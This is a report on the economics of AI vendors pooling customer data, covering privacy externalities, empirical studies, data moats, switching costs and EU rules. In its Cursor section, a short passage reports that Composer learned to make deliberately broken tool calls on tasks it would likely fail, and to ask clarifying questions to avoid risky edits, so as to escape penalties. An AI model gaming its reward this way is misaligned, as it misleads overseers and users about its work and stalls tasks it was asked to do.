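Growth makes an opt-in rule easier for a vendor to sustain. With 1,000 shops and 5% opting in, Marlow has half a million records and an error of 2.28%, against 2.06% if every shop took part. Each shop has 22 extra mistakes a year, compared with 69 when Marlow has 100 shops. The total rises from 6,900 to about 22,000, but Marlow has ten times the revenue. A big vendor could therefore offer opt-in and advertise it. Growth doesn't help a lookup pool in this way, because with 5% of shops contributing it still misses about 95% of the matches.

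### Why customers seldom supply the restraint

Suppose each shop would pay £50 a year to keep its records out of the pool, since they are about its own trade. If one shop withdraws while the other 99 stay, its extra mistakes cost it about £2 a year, so it is better off withdrawing. But its records also save the other 99 shops about £200 a year between them, and if every shop withdraws, each loses £3,600.

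The think tank ITIF (2017) uses this free-rider problem to argue against opt-in privacy rules. Many benefits of shared data, such as lighter traffic or better medical research, reach people who contribute nothing, so too few would volunteer. Cong and Mayer agree that individuals ignore how their data affects others, but they show that, while evenly matched platforms end up with too little data, a platform that is far ahead can get too much, because users don't consider the market power their data helps it build. They propose a users' union that would set the terms for everyone.

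Marlow has simpler remedies. Under a reciprocity rule, a shop that withholds its records loses access to the shared model. Keeping privacy worth £50 to it would mean £3,600 in extra fraud and lost sales, so the shop will contribute, and it may later defend the pool against regulators. An opt-out default works nearly as well without a threat, because most shops never look at the setting.

A vendor can also make leaving the pool unpleasant. *The Regulatory Trade-Off* (Sellitto, 2026) models platforms that combine a person's data across several services. Someone who dislikes this opts out if δd is greater than c, where d is how much the platform combines, δ is the harm from each unit and c is the burden of opting out. That burden can be a subscription fee, a worse service or time spent changing settings. A platform that wants to combine more data without more people opting out therefore has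 a reason to raise c. Sellitto finds that lowering this burden reliably helps users, while forcing platforms to keep data separate helps only if the harm to privacy outweighs the gains in quality and advertising.

Reciprocity works badly with a large chain, which gains little from the pooled data and may not want to help its competitors. The chain also brings the vendor enough business to bargain over the terms.

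### Costs to people outside the contract

Shoppers have no say in these deals. Economists call a deal's effect on someone outside it an externality. A data externality arises when one person's data reveals something about another. For example, some American car insurers offer a discount to drivers who let a device track their driving. Careful drivers are the most likely to accept, so insurers can infer that those who decline are riskier and charge them more, even though they disclosed nothing.

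Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work out what this does to the price of data. In their simplest case, a platform wants to predict one characteristic of each of two people, and the two characteristics have a correlation of ρ. Each person's data is a noisy measurement of their own characteristic. If only one of them sells, the platform learns half of what there is to know about the seller and ρ²/2 of what there is to know about the other. If both sell, the lowest price each will accept is

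v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

where v is what complete exposure would cost that person.

If complete knowledge of a person is worth £100 to the platform and costs that person £200, the data should stay private. It does when the two people are unrelated, because selling would cost the seller £100 in privacy and bring the platform only £50. With ρ at 0.9, however, the platform can offer each person about £44, and both accept. Each loses £125 of privacy and ends up £81 worse off after payment. Anyone who refuses alone is also £81 worse off, because the other person's data reveals so much about them. The platform gains £37, so the three of them together lose £125.

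The result depends on some strong assumptions: people know how closely their data match other people's, the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when more than one outcome is stable, the platform gets the one it prefers. At £44 it would be just as stable for both people to refuse, because anyone who sold alone would lose privacy worth £100. Agreeing to refuse would be much harder for a million strangers than for two friends.

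Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the market works well if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values their data have nothing in common with anyone else, but can work very badly when people who don't mind sharing resemble people who mind very much. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem. *Personalization and Privacy Choice* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) likewise finds that more competition or better data security can leave consumers worse off by encouraging more of them to share.

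Other people's data can also be useful. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that buys data from consumers, shows it to all of them, and sells it to a producer that sets a personal price for each. Consumers learn from one another how much they will like the product, and the producer learns how much it can charge. The effect on one consumer when everyone else shares is

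½(G_all − G_own) − ⅜G_others

where each G is the share of the variation in what consumers would pay that a set of data explains: everyone's data, the consumer's own, or everybody else's. Suppose other people's data explains 88%. A consumer who already knows the product well, with 80% explained by their own data and 92% by everyone's, has a score of 0.06 − 0.33, a clear loss. For a newcomer with 10% and 88%, the score is 0.39 − 0.33, a small gain.

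The intermediary pays consumers only for what their own data adds. If it sells anonymous, market-wide data, each person's data adds less as more people join, so each payment shrinks. Bergemann and colleagues find that an intermediary facing similar consumers prefers to anonymize their data. In this model, anonymity protects people from personalized prices but doesn't give anyone a reason to withhold their data.

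Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, consider how a service's data collection harms people who don't use it. Suppose it costs each user £5 in lost privacy and each non-user £3. Staying away saves only £2, so a monopolist needs to compensate each user for only £2. It can then collect more sensitive data than would be best for society, even if everyone understands what they are agreeing to. Requiring opt-in consent may not help, because the firm can offer a discount to people who say yes. Banning the discount helps, but may not be enough if the harm to others is large.

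These models fit Marlow imperfectly. Their consumers get an offer they could refuse, while Marlow's shoppers get none. The models also assume that being predictable is harmful, but a fraud model that has learned from other shoppers may help an honest person by letting an unusual payment through, or hurt them by blocking it because thieves buy the same things.

*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) shows that the harm can depend on whether a seller's estimate crosses a threshold. For example, an insurer that can charge £3 or £1 expects to earn more from £3 if it thinks over a third of similar customers would pay it. Data about one customer that raises its estimate for the others from 30% to 35% triples their price, and data that lowers it from 35% to 30% does the reverse. The effect disappears if insurers compete perfectly. Sun finds that letting customers veto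 the use of other people's records in setting their own prices is better than either a ban or no rule.

A learning pool produces gains because people resemble one another, and the same resemblance puts the data subject in a weak position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that individual refusal can't solve this problem and that limits have to restrict the inference itself, for instance through a purpose limit that forbids the vendor from drawing it.

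### What pushes the other way

Strict limits can increase the data a vendor receives as well as reduce it. *In Privacy We Trust* sets out two predictions from earlier research: stronger protection may alert people to the risks and make them share less, or it may reassure them and make them share more. Suppose Marlow has an opt-in pool with five shops and promises to delete records after six months instead of a year. If the promise persuades five similar shops to join, Marlow will have as many records as before.

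Breaking a promise can also drive away a vendor's customers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes a public complaint from someone who planned to change email provider after 20 years, having learned that a feature required access to all their messages for training. But people who post complaints are not typical customers, and those who plan to leave may not do so. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) raises the concern that the value of private messages for AI may come to outweigh the older commercial reasons for protecting them, even at Apple, which built its brand on privacy.

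Legal liability may be a stronger deterrent. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, so a vendor that misuses one shop's records could lose the model that serves all 100. Suppose Marlow could gain the full £99,000 a year by ignoring its one-month rule, and losing the model would cost it £2 million. A 5% annual chance of losing the model would mean an expected loss of £100,000 a year, more than the gain. If the FTC now orders deletion less often, the deterrent is proportionally weaker.

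In January 2024, FTC staff warned that a promise in an advertisement binds a company as much as one in a contract, and that saying nothing about an important use of data can be deceptive. A vendor that takes its business customers' commercially sensitive information may also break competition law.

Stored records attract thieves. Ramadorai, Uettwiller and Walther (2025) found in *Privacy Policies and Consumer Data Extraction* that, among about 6,000 American firms between 2016 and 2023, those that had suffered a cyber-intrusion collected more data and set more tracking cookies. Larger firms also collect more data and may attract more attacks, so data collection may not fully explain why some firms were breached. With a learning pool, fear of a breach may lead Marlow to delete the payment files promptly but keep the model.

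Some customers will pay to keep their data out of a shared pool. If a chain with a million records leaves a pool it shares with 100 small shops, the extra mistakes cost the small shops about £11,700 a year in total. Marlow gains if the chain pays more than that for isolation, and the chain may do so to keep its lead over the small shops. A vendor could therefore sell isolation to its largest customers and pool everyone else. The small shops would be the last to get an isolation limit, and they would also lose the most from one.

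### Telling the pressure apart from cheap storage and carelessness

Vendors can also have loose data limits for more mundane reasons. Storage is cheap and deleting records takes engineers' time, so a company may keep everything, or nobody may have written the program that was supposed to delete the files. Each explanation leaves different evidence.

| What to look at | Structural pressure | Cheap storage | Carelessness |
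|---|---|---|---|
| Records that no shared model or list uses | The vendor deletes them readily | The vendor keeps them | Some survive by accident |
| Separation between customers | Weaker in products that gain from pooling | Unaffected, since the files just sit there | Fails in random places, including products that gain nothing |
| Default settings | Sharing is on where pooling helps | No pattern | Mistakes in both directions, some of them too strict |
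| A demand to delete | The vendor gives up the files and fights for the model | The vendor objects to the engineering cost | The vendor complies once reminded |
| Growth in customers | Learning pools can relax, lookup pools can't | No link to the type of pool | No link to the type of pool |

The cleanest comparison is between two products from the same company, one that learns across customers and one that doesn't. They share managers, lawyers and storage costs, so a looser limit on the product that pools customer data is hard to attribute to any of those. It would also help to observe vendors after a better algorithm reduces the data they need. They should then become easier to bargain with if structural pressure caused their loose limits, but not if carelessness did.

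Vendors may set looser limits where pooling matters more because their customers want pooling. Shops that want good fraud detection may ask for pooled data, and a vendor that provides it is doing its job. A vendor's resistance to a limit that its customers or data subjects have asked for is stronger evidence of pressure.

A vendor may also want more records even when no record helps it predict anything about a different person. *The Value of Data Records* (Galperti, Levkun and Perego, 2022) describes a marketplace that knows which buyers would pay £1 for a product and which would pay £2. If it wants to help buyers, it can mix equal numbers of both into one group, so that the seller earns as much at £1 as at £2 and may choose the lower price. The £1 buyers make the discount possible for the £2 buyers, so the marketplace may gain by merging its database with another.

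Existing evidence supports structural pressure only loosely. Ramadorai and colleagues found that data practices differ more within industries than between them, so standard industry wording doesn't explain what companies collect. Firms with moderate technical skills collected the most data and seemed to pass it on, while the most skilled firms collected less and seemed to receive and process data from others. We would expect this pattern if data flows to the companies best able to learn from it. But the researchers inferred it partly from how often words like "share" and "receive" appear near "data" in annual reports, and they did not measure whether one customer's data improved the product for another.

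## What measurements say pooled data is worth

Marlow's figures so far come from an invented formula. Real measurements are scarce because a vendor would have to run a worse version of its product to find out what its data adds. Researchers have mostly studied what changed when a company gained or lost some data.

A fraud vendor could measure the gain from pooling directly by training one model on every shop's records and another on the bookshop's alone, then counting each model's mistakes at the bookshop. The published studies each measure something slightly different, such as what happened when one territory's data dropped out or when a search engine used only a fraction of its click records.

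### LinkedIn's missing Hong Kong data

*The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares employers in Hong Kong and Singapore to see whether hiring suffered when LinkedIn stopped training generative AI models on Hong Kong members' data. LinkedIn had begun training on its members' profiles, posts and activity in August 2024, with the setting on by default. It stopped in Hong Kong on 11 October, after the city's privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed on 3 November 2025. Singapore, which has a similar economy and a similar mix of LinkedIn members, had no such restriction.

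They subtracted the change among Singapore employers from the change among Hong Kong employers over the same months, which cancels out anything that affected both cities equally. The records came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public career profiles and job advertisements and says it covers 76% of Hong Kong's labour force and 83% of Singapore's. The main comparison covers the year before and the year after the restriction.

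| Outcome | Average | Change in Hong Kong relative to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Workers joining or leaving each month, per 1,000 employees | 13.6 | +2.0 (15%) |
| Days a vacancy stays advertised | 31.0 | +3.4 (11%) |
| Vacancies that match a later hire | 24.9% | −1.4 points (5.7%) |
| Vacancies that match a hire within six months | 20.7% | −0.75 points (3.6%) |
| Average length of employment, in days | 573 | −3.8 (0.7%) |

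Wages fell by about 2%. If workers had been changing jobs because they had better offers, wages should have risen.

The rest of the timeline is consistent with the same explanation. Turnover fell in both cities when LinkedIn began training on members' data, and Hong Kong's match rate recovered after LinkedIn resumed the training. Small firms, firms with junior staff and firms that hired mostly through outside recruitment sites lost the most. About 22% of the firms advertised only on LinkedIn, and most of those were small. Hong Kong users also complained more about recommendations in app reviews during the restriction, and these complaints fell back afterwards.

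LinkedIn also has an ordinary network effect, since members and recruiters use it to find each other. The restriction didn't affect that and changed only what the models could learn. The models could still learn from members in other countries, so the study estimates what local data adds to an already enormous pool. If the estimate is right, records from other countries were a poor substitute for local ones. A curve that treats every record as equally useful, as Marlow's does, would not show this difference.

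LinkedIn does not seem to have lost much business from the drop in quality. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in the number of vacancies advertised there, so employers apparently put up with slower hiring and stayed. A vendor whose customers stay despite lower quality loses less from a data limit than one would expect from the hiring figures.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues could not see LinkedIn's algorithms. They cite its engineering posts to argue that its generative models power job recommendations, but they cannot show that the models that lost Hong Kong's data did the matching. The estimates also vary widely. Adding South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to the comparison shrank the estimated rise in turnover from 2.0 workers per 1,000 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues describe the wider results as similar, which is true of the length of employment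 but not of turnover. Comparing the United States and Britain, where LinkedIn kept its access, with the European Union, where it had none, gave a gap in turnover of 0.5.

The early gains also look too fast, because a company needs time to train and release a model, and the people hired through it need time to stay or leave. Turnover fell by about 4 workers per 1,000, nearly a third, as soon as training began in August 2024. That test had no comparison market either, so an ordinary seasonal dip could have caused the same fall in both cities. The direction of the Hong Kong result is more believable than the 15% figure.

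### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with one key or keeps typing. Cursor learns from either response whether the suggestion was good, without paying anyone to label it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor's September 2025 account by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

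Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher average reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns nothing. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

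The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they got about as many useful suggestions as before and dismissed fewer bad ones. For example, if users had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and dismiss about 49 instead of 70.

This training method needs reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions before it trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives about 33 million in two hours. A customer that made one in every thousand of those requests would need almost three months to make 33 million, and by then the model would have changed hundreds of times.

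A single customer might not need 33 million requests to improve a model of its own. Cursor did not publish a version trained on half the data, so it is unknown how much the improvement depends on the amount of data. Judging by its method, Cursor could delete the reactions after a day and lose little, but a rule that kept each customer's reactions separate would slow the whole process.

In March 2026 Cursor reported using the same approach on Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are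 smaller than Tab's. The signal is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of data to see any progress, which is a reason to pool customers' data.

More data could also teach the model the wrong thing. Composer sometimes calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since Cursor did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Engineers fixed both problems by changing how they scored the data, but until then extra users would have reinforced the bad habits.

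User data is only one ingredient in these products. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, which is openly available, then trained it further on code and gave it large-scale practice in a close imitation of the Cursor environment. A rival could start from the same base. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could learn from one customer's work without pooling data across customers.

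### Search engines and Amazon's forecasts

Search engines learn from clicks in much the same way, and researchers have studied them for longer. A 2017 study by He and colleagues compared several hundred billion searches on two large engines. People clicked the top result more often when the engine had seen the query many times before, but each additional search helped less. In 2023, Schaefer and Sapi used Yahoo data to show that results improved faster when an engine could also follow individual users over time.

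The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that had changed how long they kept their logs under pressure from policymakers. They found little evidence that shorter storage made searches less accurate.

In all these studies, researchers could not choose how much data an engine had. Queries that many people type may also be easier to answer, so better results for them may not come from more data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided this problem by working with Cliqz, a small German search engine. One night in April 2020, Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm 12 times, using between 0.1% and 100% of its click data.

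The researchers then had people rate the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. Each set of results got about four ratings, and the raters didn't know which engine it came from or how much data the engine had used.

Quality stopped improving for popular queries with about 20% of Cliqz's data, but was still improving for rare queries with all of it. The rare queries were the least popular 95% of distinct queries. People typed each one about once a week, and together these queries made up 74% of the traffic.

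The comparison with larger engines supports the same conclusion. Raters scored Cliqz, Bing and Google about equally on popular queries, but on rare ones Google's scores fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a lot. Google's algorithm could be better, but the experiment shows that data accounts for at least part of the gap. It cannot show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data, and Cliqz closed soon afterwards.

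Cliqz shrank its data by multiplying each page's click count for a query by the chosen fraction and rounding down. A page with a single click therefore disappeared at every level below 100%, whereas an engine that really had half the data would have kept about half of those pages. This probably makes the slope for rare queries somewhat too steep. Klein and colleagues, however, think their estimates are too low, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data and because real small samples are noisier than scaled-down ones.

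Another experiment tested the value of a rival's data. A smaller Chinese search engine, working with Lei, Chen and Sen, stopped showing some randomly chosen users the search suggestions that drew on the market leader's data. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%. The engine could adjust to the loss, so the drop may understate the data's value.

Sales forecasting gives a different answer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, measured how Amazon's forecasts improved with the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which each product had been on sale, T. Theory suggested that the error would shrink in line with

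1/√N + 1/√T

so that more products and longer histories would both help, at a diminishing rate. In practice longer histories helped, and more products made almost no difference.

If Marlow's records behaved like this, with shops in place of products, isolation would cost it almost nothing and early deletion would cost it more. That would reverse the ranking in the earlier example, where isolation cost Marlow £360,000 a year and deletion after a month cost £99,000. The comparison is limited because a longer sales history at Amazon already combines many people's purchases, and because a study of one retailer can't show whether two retailers would forecast better together.

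### The case against data moats

Investors call an advantage that rivals can't easily copy a "moat". Rampell, Pande and Chokshi (2016), in *Data Network Effects*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were fairly hopeful that data could provide one, though they warned that a huge collection of data isn't a network effect by itself. Casado and Lauten (2019) wrote in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* that such an advantage rarely lasts.

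"The Empty Promise of Data Moats" argues mainly that data lacks ordinary economies of scale, in which each additional unit gets cheaper. A company collects the easy and common cases first, and then has to spend more to find each new case, which helps fewer customers. The essay's example is a customer support chatbot studied by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs. A modest effort covered the common questions, such as where a parcel was, but people phrase most questions in their own way, and many questions come up only once. Coverage levelled off at about 40%, after which more transcripts brought no advantage.

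Casado and Lauten also point out, as Hagiu and Wright do, that data goes stale and that rivals can find other sources. They know of a start-up with a handful of engineers that used artificial data to beat two giant competitors with decades of records. Casado later said in an interview, quoted in From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data*, that the next piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger.

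Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, make a similar case about generative AI. They wrote the 2026 paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours markets over regulation. Their best evidence is the record of new firms entering markets. Google had far more user data than OpenAI, yet in December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 14.6%. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In earlier contests, Google overtook Yahoo with fewer users and less data, and TikTok grew alongside a much larger Instagram.

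They also argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. A face recognition system for a large American city will work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one sex or race. A company that already has a million representative faces gains little from adding more, while the cost of cleaning and labelling keeps rising. Better engineering can further reduce the need for data, as it did for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a much lower training cost.

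Much of this is persuasive, and language models have strengthened the argument about chatbots since 2019. A modern chatbot can recognise a question about a missing parcel even when it is phrased in a way the chatbot wasn't trained on, so the vendor no longer needs transcripts covering every phrasing.

The list of successful entrants is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out companies that never started. Klein and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a dominant firm can use its extra data to copy any rival's improvement cheaply. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival. Abbott and Marar's examples show that companies can enter a market despite a data gap, and they found more such cases in generative AI than the model would predict. But the examples are little evidence about markets that nobody has tried to enter.

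Even if data rarely keeps rivals out for long, a vendor may still want to pool it for short-term gains. The six chatbot developers in King and Saade's survey compete hard with one another, and all train on customers' chats by default. Strong competition may even make a small gain in quality more tempting.

### Rare events, fresh data and shared lists

Rare events support the sceptics only when they don't recur. Chaganty's chatbot got nothing from questions that people asked only once, because a record of a question that nobody asks again has no further use. Cliqz got a lot from queries that people typed once a week, because each query left about 50 records a year and Cliqz could also use clicks from similar queries.

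Pooling data helps Marlow with an unusual scam that moves from shop to shop, but not with a mistake caused by one shop's odd refund policy. The sceptics' argument is strong only for products whose rare cases don't recur among other customers. A vendor can check whether they do by counting how often a case that is new to one customer is already in another customer's records.

Fresh data is a clearer argument against the sceptics. Casado and Lauten treat staleness as a weakness, since an old collection loses its value. But a rival can buy or crawl an old collection more easily than it can get today's data, and it certainly can't buy programmers' reactions to a suggestion that Cursor's model made an hour ago, because nobody else runs that model. The gain may still be modest, as with the 2.28% for Composer, and anyone can collect reactions to their own model.

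Lookup pools are the clearest exception. Casado and Lauten concede that the credit reporting companies Equifax and Experian and the records company LexisNexis have dominated their markets for decades, with access to data that others couldn't easily get. None of the usual substitutes works for these pools. A better algorithm can't determine whether someone missed a loan payment, an artificial record of a missed payment would be false information about a real person, and a representative sample doesn't help a lender who needs one applicant's history.

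Long dominance doesn't measure how much each contributor adds, though. It could also come from regulation or old contracts with banks. Abbott and Marar's paper concerns generative AI and doesn't settle the matter. A vendor that runs a lookup pool could measure the gain more easily than Cursor or LinkedIn can, by counting the useful matches that came from another customer's records. A licence plate camera company, for example, could count those that came from another agency's cameras.

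### Which products gain from other customers' data

In the table, a steep return means quality was still rising clearly at the largest amount of data measured. The last column is an inference from the evidence, since few of these studies tested a data limit directly. The fraud detection row is closest to Marlow, and its return is unknown because Stripe's 92% figure doesn't measure how much pooling data reduces fraud.

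| Product | Evidence | Return to other customers' data | Limit likely to cost the vendor most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, rare queries | Klein and colleagues' experiment with Cliqz | Steep | Isolation, or deletion before a query comes round again |
| Search, popular queries | The same experiment | Flat above about 20% of a small engine's data | None, unless very strict |
| Code completion | Cursor's results for Tab | Positive, slope unknown | Isolation |
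| Coding agents | Cursor's live test of Composer | Small and positive, slope unknown | Isolation |
| Job matching | Chen and colleagues' study of Hong Kong | Probably positive, size uncertain | A ban on training with local members' data |
| Sales forecasting | Bajari and colleagues' study of Amazon | Flat for more products, unknown for more retailers | Deletion of old sales records |
| Customer support chatbots | Chaganty's chart in Casado and Lauten | Flat once the pool covers common questions | Probably none |
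| General-purpose AI models | Abbott and Marar's record of market entry | Unknown, though newcomers have competed without a large user base | Unknown |
| Credit files and suspect lists | Decades of dominance by a few credit reporting companies | Unmeasured, probably steep | Isolation |
| Payment fraud detection | Stripe's figure for cards it has seen before | Unknown | Unknown |

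## Switching costs and the power to change the terms

A vendor that wants looser data limits may be unable to get them if its customers can easily leave. Suppose Marlow has promised its 100 shops that it will delete payment records after a month. Keeping the records for a year would prevent mistakes that cost the shops a total of £99,000 a year. If each shop pays Marlow £5,000 a year, losing 20 of them would cost it £100,000, more than it could earn even by charging the shops the full value of every mistake it prevented. Marlow therefore gains from loosening the rule only if most of the shops would stay, either because they don't mind the change or because leaving is difficult.

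### Low prices first, harvesting later

A customer faces a switching cost when it has invested in something that works only with its current vendor and would have to invest again to use another. Learning a software package is a common example. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that vendors compete hard for new customers because they can charge those customers more once switching has become expensive.

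Suppose it costs any vendor £1,000 a year to serve a shop, and changing vendors costs the shop £600. In the second year Marlow can charge the shop almost £1,600, because moving to a rival that sells at cost would be no cheaper. Every vendor expects this, so they compete for the shop in the first year until the price falls to about £400. Over two years the shop pays about £2,000, the same as it would have with no switching cost.

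Economists call the second-year price rise "harvesting." HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, can do something similar. A clause quoted in *HubSpot Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lets HubSpot raise a customer's fee to the current list price at renewal with 30 days' notice. A customer that joined at a discount can then lose it.

Early discounts may not make up for higher prices later. Klemperer reports that in most models switching costs raise vendors' profits, because vendors concentrate on their existing customers and do little to win customers from rivals. In 2005 there was little convincing evidence from real markets either way. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer are more hopeful about some markets, where competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition.

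A vendor can also harvest by loosening its data terms. Suppose Marlow would gain £300 a year from using the shop's records more freely, and the shop would pay £200 a year to prevent it. Marlow can loosen the terms, charge £1,400, and be £100 better off than if it kept the old terms and charged £1,600. If the records were worth only £100 to Marlow, it would do better to keep the old terms and charge the higher price. Lock-in lets a vendor harvest, and the vendor does better taking data than money when pooling the data is worth more to it than the customer would pay to prevent it.

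A vendor can also loosen data terms for locked-in customers with less resistance than it would meet if it raised prices. A price rise appears on the invoice, while a longer storage period doesn't appear anywhere the shop is likely to look. The first-year discount compensates only customers that expect the terms to loosen, and a shop that believes Marlow's deletion promise has no reason to ask for one. The shoppers whose data is in the records get no discount.

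Vendors that offer everyone the same terms have to choose between profiting more from existing customers and attracting new ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with many customers set higher prices because they have more existing customers to profit from. If data terms work the same way, the largest vendors will be the first to loosen their limits on data use, and new vendors can win customers by offering stricter limits.

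### What a customer loses by leaving

The bookshop would find it hard to leave Marlow partly because of its own payment history. Marlow's system may have data showing that one regular customer places a large order every December, and a new vendor might block that order. The bookshop can largely solve this problem by taking its payment records with it.

Staff habits and connections to other software are harder to move. The new system has to work with the shop's till, website and accounts. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists costs that never appear on the old provider's bill, such as paying engineers to test and reconnect applications, paying two providers for a period, and rebuilding any feature the new system lacks.

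A multi-year contract can add a penalty for leaving early. It can also protect the customer by fixing the data terms for the same period, unless the vendor has kept the right to revise them.

Customers can also lock themselves in by adapting a model to their own work. OpenAI's *Business terms* let customers use the output of its models to fine-tune (train further) models within OpenAI's service, but not to develop models that compete with it. The terms make an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't share them. A hotel chain that has tuned a chatbot on a year of OpenAI's answers would probably have to start again with another vendor, whereas it could reuse answers written by its own staff.

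A customer that switches loses the pool immediately, and this can be its largest loss. In Marlow's 100-shop pool, the bookshop has 220 mistakes a year. If it moves to a rival whose pool has 25 shops, including the bookshop, it has 240, at an extra cost of £400 a year. If no rival pools data, it has 400, at an extra cost of £3,600 a year. The loss is greater with a lookup pool, because a rival's list drawn from a quarter as many shops would miss about three-quarters of the matches.

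Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between lock-in from switching costs and lock-in from network effects. Switching costs give a vendor power over customers that have already bought, while network effects give it power over other customers too. A shop that joined Marlow yesterday has no history there and no trained staff, but it would lose as much pool quality by leaving as one that joined five years ago.

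A shop that switches vendors loses accuracy because the other shops stay behind. If all 100 shops moved to one new vendor and each brought a year's records, that vendor could train an equally accurate model. Klemperer notes that customers could in theory sign contracts that take effect only if enough others join, but such contracts seem to be rare.

### What an export leaves behind

Portability, the right or ability to take one's data to another vendor, doesn't solve this problem. The bookshop can export its payment records, but a new vendor that trains a model on them alone will make 400 mistakes a year instead of 220. The difference comes from the other 99 shops' records, which the bookshop has no right to take.

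Marlow loses almost nothing when the bookshop leaves, because its model keeps what it learned from the shop. A shop that has supplied records for years leaves with only its own records.

### What the EU's switching rules cover

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud service. The provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to help the customer move, and must keep the service running during the move. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider has to justify a longer period, up to seven months. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it.

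From 12 January 2027 providers can't charge for switching, and until then they can charge only what the switch costs them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the switching right is in effect termination for convenience, the right to end a contract without giving a reason. That weakens multi-year contracts, although the Act still allows proportionate penalties for leaving early.

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Top 10 Questions About the EU Data Act* that these rules do not necessarily cover all software sold as an online service. Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must help customers reach a similar level of service with the new provider. A software vendor like Marlow would have to provide the data and open interfaces for moving it, but would not have to help the customer reach a similar level of service elsewhere.

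The Act also excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property from the data customers can export. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, customers can essentially take only the content they uploaded. The checklist *EU Data Act Cloud and Edge Computing Services* advises providers to protect innovation derived from customers' use of the service when they decide what customers can export. Marlow's shared model would almost certainly count as Marlow's own. The duty to erase covers exportable data, so it probably doesn't cover the model either.

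The bookshop might recover part of the loss through its fraud scores. The Act's definition of exportable data includes output as well as input, so the bookshop could ask for the score Marlow gave each of its payments. A new vendor could then train a model to imitate those scores. That model would pick up some of what Marlow's model had learned from the other shops' records, but only about payments like the bookshop's own. Marlow could object that the scores reveal a trade secret.

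The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the Data Act and the GDPR. EU governments settled their position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

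### How vendors change the terms

Software contracts often incorporate terms that the vendor publishes online and can edit, such as HubSpot's *Product Specific Terms* (2025). In the 2024 version, HubSpot said it updated the page by posting a revised copy and asked customers to check back. Under HubSpot's *General Terms* (2026), using the product counts as agreeing to the terms. HubSpot announces changes inside the product, or by email to customers who have signed up for updates.

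Vendors can revise their terms frequently. ConductAtlas recorded changes to HubSpot's terms on 27 August and 17 September 2026, after a July revision that explicitly allowed HubSpot to train AI models on customer data. Some revisions are small, like the September one, which altered five of 306 sentences, but a customer has to read every revision to find the ones that matter.

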